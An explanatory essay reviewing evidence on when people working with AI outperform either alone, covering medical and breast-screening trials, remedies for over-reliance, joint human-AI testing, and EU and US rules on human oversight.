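*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

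People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of 0.54). One group of researchers tested AI systems that were right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

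The problem does not appear to be fading. In *AutoAnalysis*, an update to the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost all of them new, on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Earlier evidence had given some reason for hope. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

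The update has some weaknesses. Most experimenters never tested the AI alone, so the shortfall is based on 171 comparisons out of 1,955. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The benchmark is also slightly unfair, because the better performer is chosen after the results are in, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. In a small experiment, the higher of two scores is partly luck.

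Experiments with doctors and stronger models are mostly consistent with the update. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians each received six cases adapted from real requests for a specialist's advice. Physicians wrote better treatment plans when they could use GPT-5.4, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the AI. *RareLens* (2026) also reports that physicians did better with an AI system for rare diseases, but not as well as the system alone.

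The clearest exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone. This is good evidence that people can add something, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models. If the pattern from 2024 holds, people will find it harder to improve on an AI as its advantage over them grows.

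### Overruling a system that is right 98% of the time

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients and gets 980 right. Doctors overrule half of its 20 wrong answers, but also 10% of its correct ones. They correct 10 errors and introduce 98, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 108.

The table compares some ways to reduce the damage. In the third row, a campaign persuades doctors to overrule the AI half as often, whether it is right or wrong. In the fourth, a colleague must approve each overruling, and approves 80% of the justified ones and 30% of the unjustified ones. In the last, the AI decides 800 clear cases alone and makes 4 errors. Doctors review the 200 hard cases, which contain the AI's other 16 errors, and overrule it at the original rates.

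| Arrangement | Correct answers overruled | Wrong answers left in place | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Doctors review everything | 98 | 10 | 108 |
| Doctors overrule half as often | 49 | 15 | 64 |
| A colleague confirms each overruling | 29 | 12 | 41 |
| Doctors review only the 200 hard cases | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Persuasion reduces errors in this example, but it still leaves three times as many as the AI alone. Sorting the cases leaves far fewer, because doctors have fewer correct answers to wrongly reject. It would leave fewer errors than the AI alone if doctors also became better at judging the hard cases. If they rejected 80% of the wrong answers in those cases and 5% of the correct ones, about 16 errors would remain.

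These totals count all errors equally. Reviewing the hard cases is better than using the AI alone if leaving a wrong answer in place does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as overruling a correct one. Reviewing every case is better than using the AI alone only if that ratio is above 9.8.

### Advice before or after the person decides

An AI can show its answer at the start or after the person has recorded their own. Early advice saves time and suits people who overlook things, such as a surgeon who needs a hint about where an artery lies. But people may then stop looking for anything the AI has not mentioned. Late advice suits people who defer to the AI too readily, because they have to examine the evidence first and can see when they disagree with it, but it is of little use to a driver with three seconds to act.

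Whether the AI gives its opinion first or second may matter less than either argument suggests. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources in both orders. Neither order clearly beat the AI alone.

Doctors who answer before seeing an AI's answer can still abandon a correct one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before and after seeing an AI's answers and cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87% of the time, so the doctors would have done slightly better by always copying it.

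When the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The cases differed in other ways too, and wrong answers with plausible sources may have been harder to spot. Still, recording their own answer did not protect these doctors from wrong AI answers that looked well supported.

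### AI as a second reader

In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram. An AI can replace one of them or add a third reading. If radiologists do not see the AI's answer before reading the mammogram, it cannot influence their reading. This arrangement helps address both over-reliance and lapses of attention.

The benefit depends on the two readers making different mistakes. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 of 100 cancers and an AI misses 15. If their errors are independent, only about 3 cancers will be missed by both. If the AI's 15 are all among the radiologist's 20, the radiologist won't catch any cancers that the AI misses. Someone also has to settle the disagreements, and that person can defer to the AI too much or too little, just as a single doctor can.

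AuntMinnie reports a Swedish study in which AI alone and one radiologist with AI each did about as well as two radiologists. The radiologist with AI also had fewer false positives overall. For routine mammograms, a hospital may therefore be able to choose between these arrangements based on other factors, such as how easily it can detect a sudden fault in the software.

### AI that sorts easy cases from hard ones

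The best evidence for any arrangement comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with almost 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the other half, an AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which cover the cancers that screening missed.

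| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom it cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance to call the AI arrangement no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise in these cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the arrangement narrowly met this criterion. The 12% fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

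The gain in the share of cancers caught is more convincing but harder to interpret. The figures imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while interval cancers fell only from 93 to 82. Most of the gain therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm.

The trial is strong evidence that AI can save work without making screening much less safe. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader. Many Swedish regions have started using the method.

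MASAI also measured what happened to patients, which most experiments on reliance don't, so its results include the effects of any errors radiologists made with the AI. Sorting is particularly useful against complacency because it concentrates people's attention on the cases most likely to need it. It works badly if the AI's worst mistakes end up among the easy cases. The British readers in the eye-tracking experiment found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. MASAI can't show whether its radiologists did the same, or how much of the benefit came from the sorting rather than the marks.

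England is now testing a similar idea on a larger scale. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme, EDITH, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Zhang (2026) writes in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Chinese news report, that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. If the results are good, some mammograms may need only one radiologist. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

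An AI can also choose who needs another test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among those who had an extra MRI scan. Much of this reduction was due to the MRI, which is a more sensitive test. The AI picked the women to offer it to, and a doctor who distrusted the AI's rating could look at the scan.

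### AI alone and people alone

It makes sense to let an AI decide when people overrule it too often or have no time to think. Waymo's robotaxis work this way within mapped areas, and airline pilots must follow their collision avoidance system almost without exception. The AI needs to do better than the people it replaces on the cases it will handle, and a safeguard has to stop it when it goes beyond its limits. It also helps if mistakes can be reversed. A hospital could let an AI clear routine scans and have radiologists reread a random 2% of them to check whether its error rate is rising.

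Language models do not yet meet this standard for general medical advice. Wu and colleagues found that following the models' recommendations directly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A doctor who considers only what the model recommends can easily miss these.

Withholding AI makes sense when people are better than it at a task and can't recognise its errors, as with the nurses who judged some patients easily until they saw a misleading prediction. It also makes sense for unusual cases missing from the AI's training data. But withholding AI can also be risky. In the same benchmark, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models. If the alternative to AI advice is a three-month wait for a specialist, the comparison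 should include the harm from waiting.

### What the remedies achieve

Organisations often keep the same arrangement and try to make people better at using it, commonly by making them answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, this did not help people tell when the AI was right.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three other remedies and found much the same limitation. They reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, good and bad. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first on their own and then after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some also saw a warning to check the advice, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some got an explanation that left out the final answer. The warning worked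 best, improving people's choices on the logic questions but not on the beans. Leaving out the answer made people better at sticking to their own correct answers, but they took much longer.

Showing the AI's confidence can work better, provided that the confidence is well calibrated. This means, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles. Well-calibrated confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20%, but poorly calibrated ones raised it by only 2%. People followed wrong answers that came with high confidence and rejected correct ones that came with low confidence. This is a problem for language models, which Ibrahim and colleagues say cannot yet express uncertainty reliably.

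The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 update, AI assistance improved people's performance more when it included explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had based its advice on did not remove the harm. The dermatologists' experience with citations suggests that this is because explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, as they do correct advice.

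Training people with known failures may help, because most users rarely see their system fail, but it may not be enough. Seeing a failure did not stop volunteers from following the fire robot, and a course on AI did not stop the Pakistani doctors from following planted errors. It might work better to keep planting errors during real work and tell people afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security does something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Hospitals would have to reveal each planted error before it could affect a patient.

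Regular practice without AI could protect skills like those that may have declined in the Polish colonoscopy clinics, though nobody knows how much is enough. If the AI improves detection, switching it off for real patients means missing some growths, so doctors should practise on recorded cases or simulators where they can. Such practice wouldn't help someone who never had the skill to catch the AI's errors.

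### Testing people and AI together

Most developers test an AI by itself and assume that a competent person will catch its mistakes. Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the nursing experiment, developed Joint Activity Testing to check this assumption before an organisation starts using a system.

Testers first collect cases from the field that range from routine to very difficult, including some that the AI handles well, some that it handles moderately well and some that it fails. People who would use the system then work through the cases with and without it. The testers compare people's performance at each level of AI performance instead of calculating one average.

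Suppose a hospital tests two warning systems and scores nurses on how well they tell emergencies from stable patients. With the first system, their scores rise by 20 points when its predictions are good and fall by 60 when they are bad. With the second, they rise by 12 and fall by 10. If 5% of predictions are bad, the first system has the higher average gain (16 points against about 11). A hospital might still prefer the second, because nurses using it can recover from its mistakes and because the rate of bad predictions may not stay at 5%.

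The test can also show what to change. The nurses paid little attention to highlighted data when a prediction was also on the screen, so the hospital could try removing the prediction and testing again. In AI Frontiers, the researchers warn against simply fixing each failure the test reveals, because no test can find every failure and a fix can create new ones. They would rather help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

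They also write that every system they have tested this way had significant weaknesses, although each had looked impressive by itself. They have an interest in promoting their method, and acknowledge that it is slow, expensive and requires expertise. They are developing software and a guide to make it easier. The argument for testing people and AI together is still strong, because a test of the algorithm alone would not have revealed the nurses' worst results.

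### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, overrule it and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

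These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers have postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

In AI Frontiers, Morey and colleagues complain that Article 14 calls for human oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. This is only partly fair, since Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. But overseers who are aware of the bias may still miss a wrong answer, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

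The US FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Software that advises doctors can avoid device regulation if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. This condition does not require that doctors actually do the review or that it helps them. The dermatologists could review the AI's sources, but the sources sometimes misled them.

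The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes between AI that assists people, AI that works with them as a team, and more autonomous systems. The agency expects developers to consider how people will understand and supervise the AI. This approach fits the evidence better than a single rule for all oversight, because the errors people make depend on what the AI does.

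### An overseer who cannot detect errors

A rule that puts a person in charge can make a system less safe. Suppose the overseer of the 98%-accurate AI rejects 5% of its answers but is no better than chance at picking the wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the overseer corrects 1 error and introduces 49. An overseer who approves everything does no direct harm, but the organisation may skip other safeguards because it believes someone is checking.

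Naming an overseer who can't judge a diagnosis can still be useful, because that person may notice that the scan belongs to another patient or that the software has frozen. They can also explain a decision to the person it affects and report a fault. But an organisation should not rely on overseers to catch errors it has never tested them on. It is also unfair to blame a doctor for missing a mistake that few doctors could have found.

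Wu and colleagues expect health systems to switch clinicians from reviewing every AI output to auditing AI systems, because reviewing everything takes too much time and concentration. Auditing suits people better in one way, because an auditor can spend an hour on a case that a busy doctor would have to approve in a minute. But an audit usually finds an error after it has reached the patient, so auditing can replace individual checks only where errors are rare or do little harm before someone finds them.

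Regulators could ask for evidence that human oversight of AI works. A hospital would plant known errors among the AI's outputs and report how many its staff caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. If staff caught few errors, the hospital would have to change how its staff work with the AI, and requiring another signature would not count as a change.

### Trials that would settle the choice

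The most useful field trial would randomly assign hospitals to use the same AI in different ways. In one group, doctors would see the AI's advice before answering, and in another, only afterwards. In a third, the AI would sort the cases and doctors would review the hard ones. Where it was safe enough, a fourth group would let the AI decide routine cases alone. The researchers would record doctors' first answers, what they checked and what happened to their patients. Under-reliance would be the bigger problem in that task if the fewest patients were harmed where doctors had less opportunity to overrule the AI, while over-reliance would be the bigger problem if the fewest were harmed where advice was delayed or withheld.

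Before the trial, the AI could run for a few months without showing anyone its answers. The hospital could then measure how often the AI was wrong on its own patients, and how often its doctors were right in those cases. Control centres could do the same with an AI that resolves conflicts, and then compare the arrangements in simulators, where a collision would hurt no one.

Such trials have to be very large because serious harm is rare. If the fall in interval cancers in MASAI is real, researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than ten times as many as MASAI had. At Swedish cancer rates, a trial of 700,000 women split equally into two groups could reliably detect only a fall of about 16% or more. For rarer injuries, such as a surgeon cutting the wrong duct, researchers would probably have to count near misses on video as well. They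 would then need to show that arrangements with fewer near misses also lead to fewer injuries.
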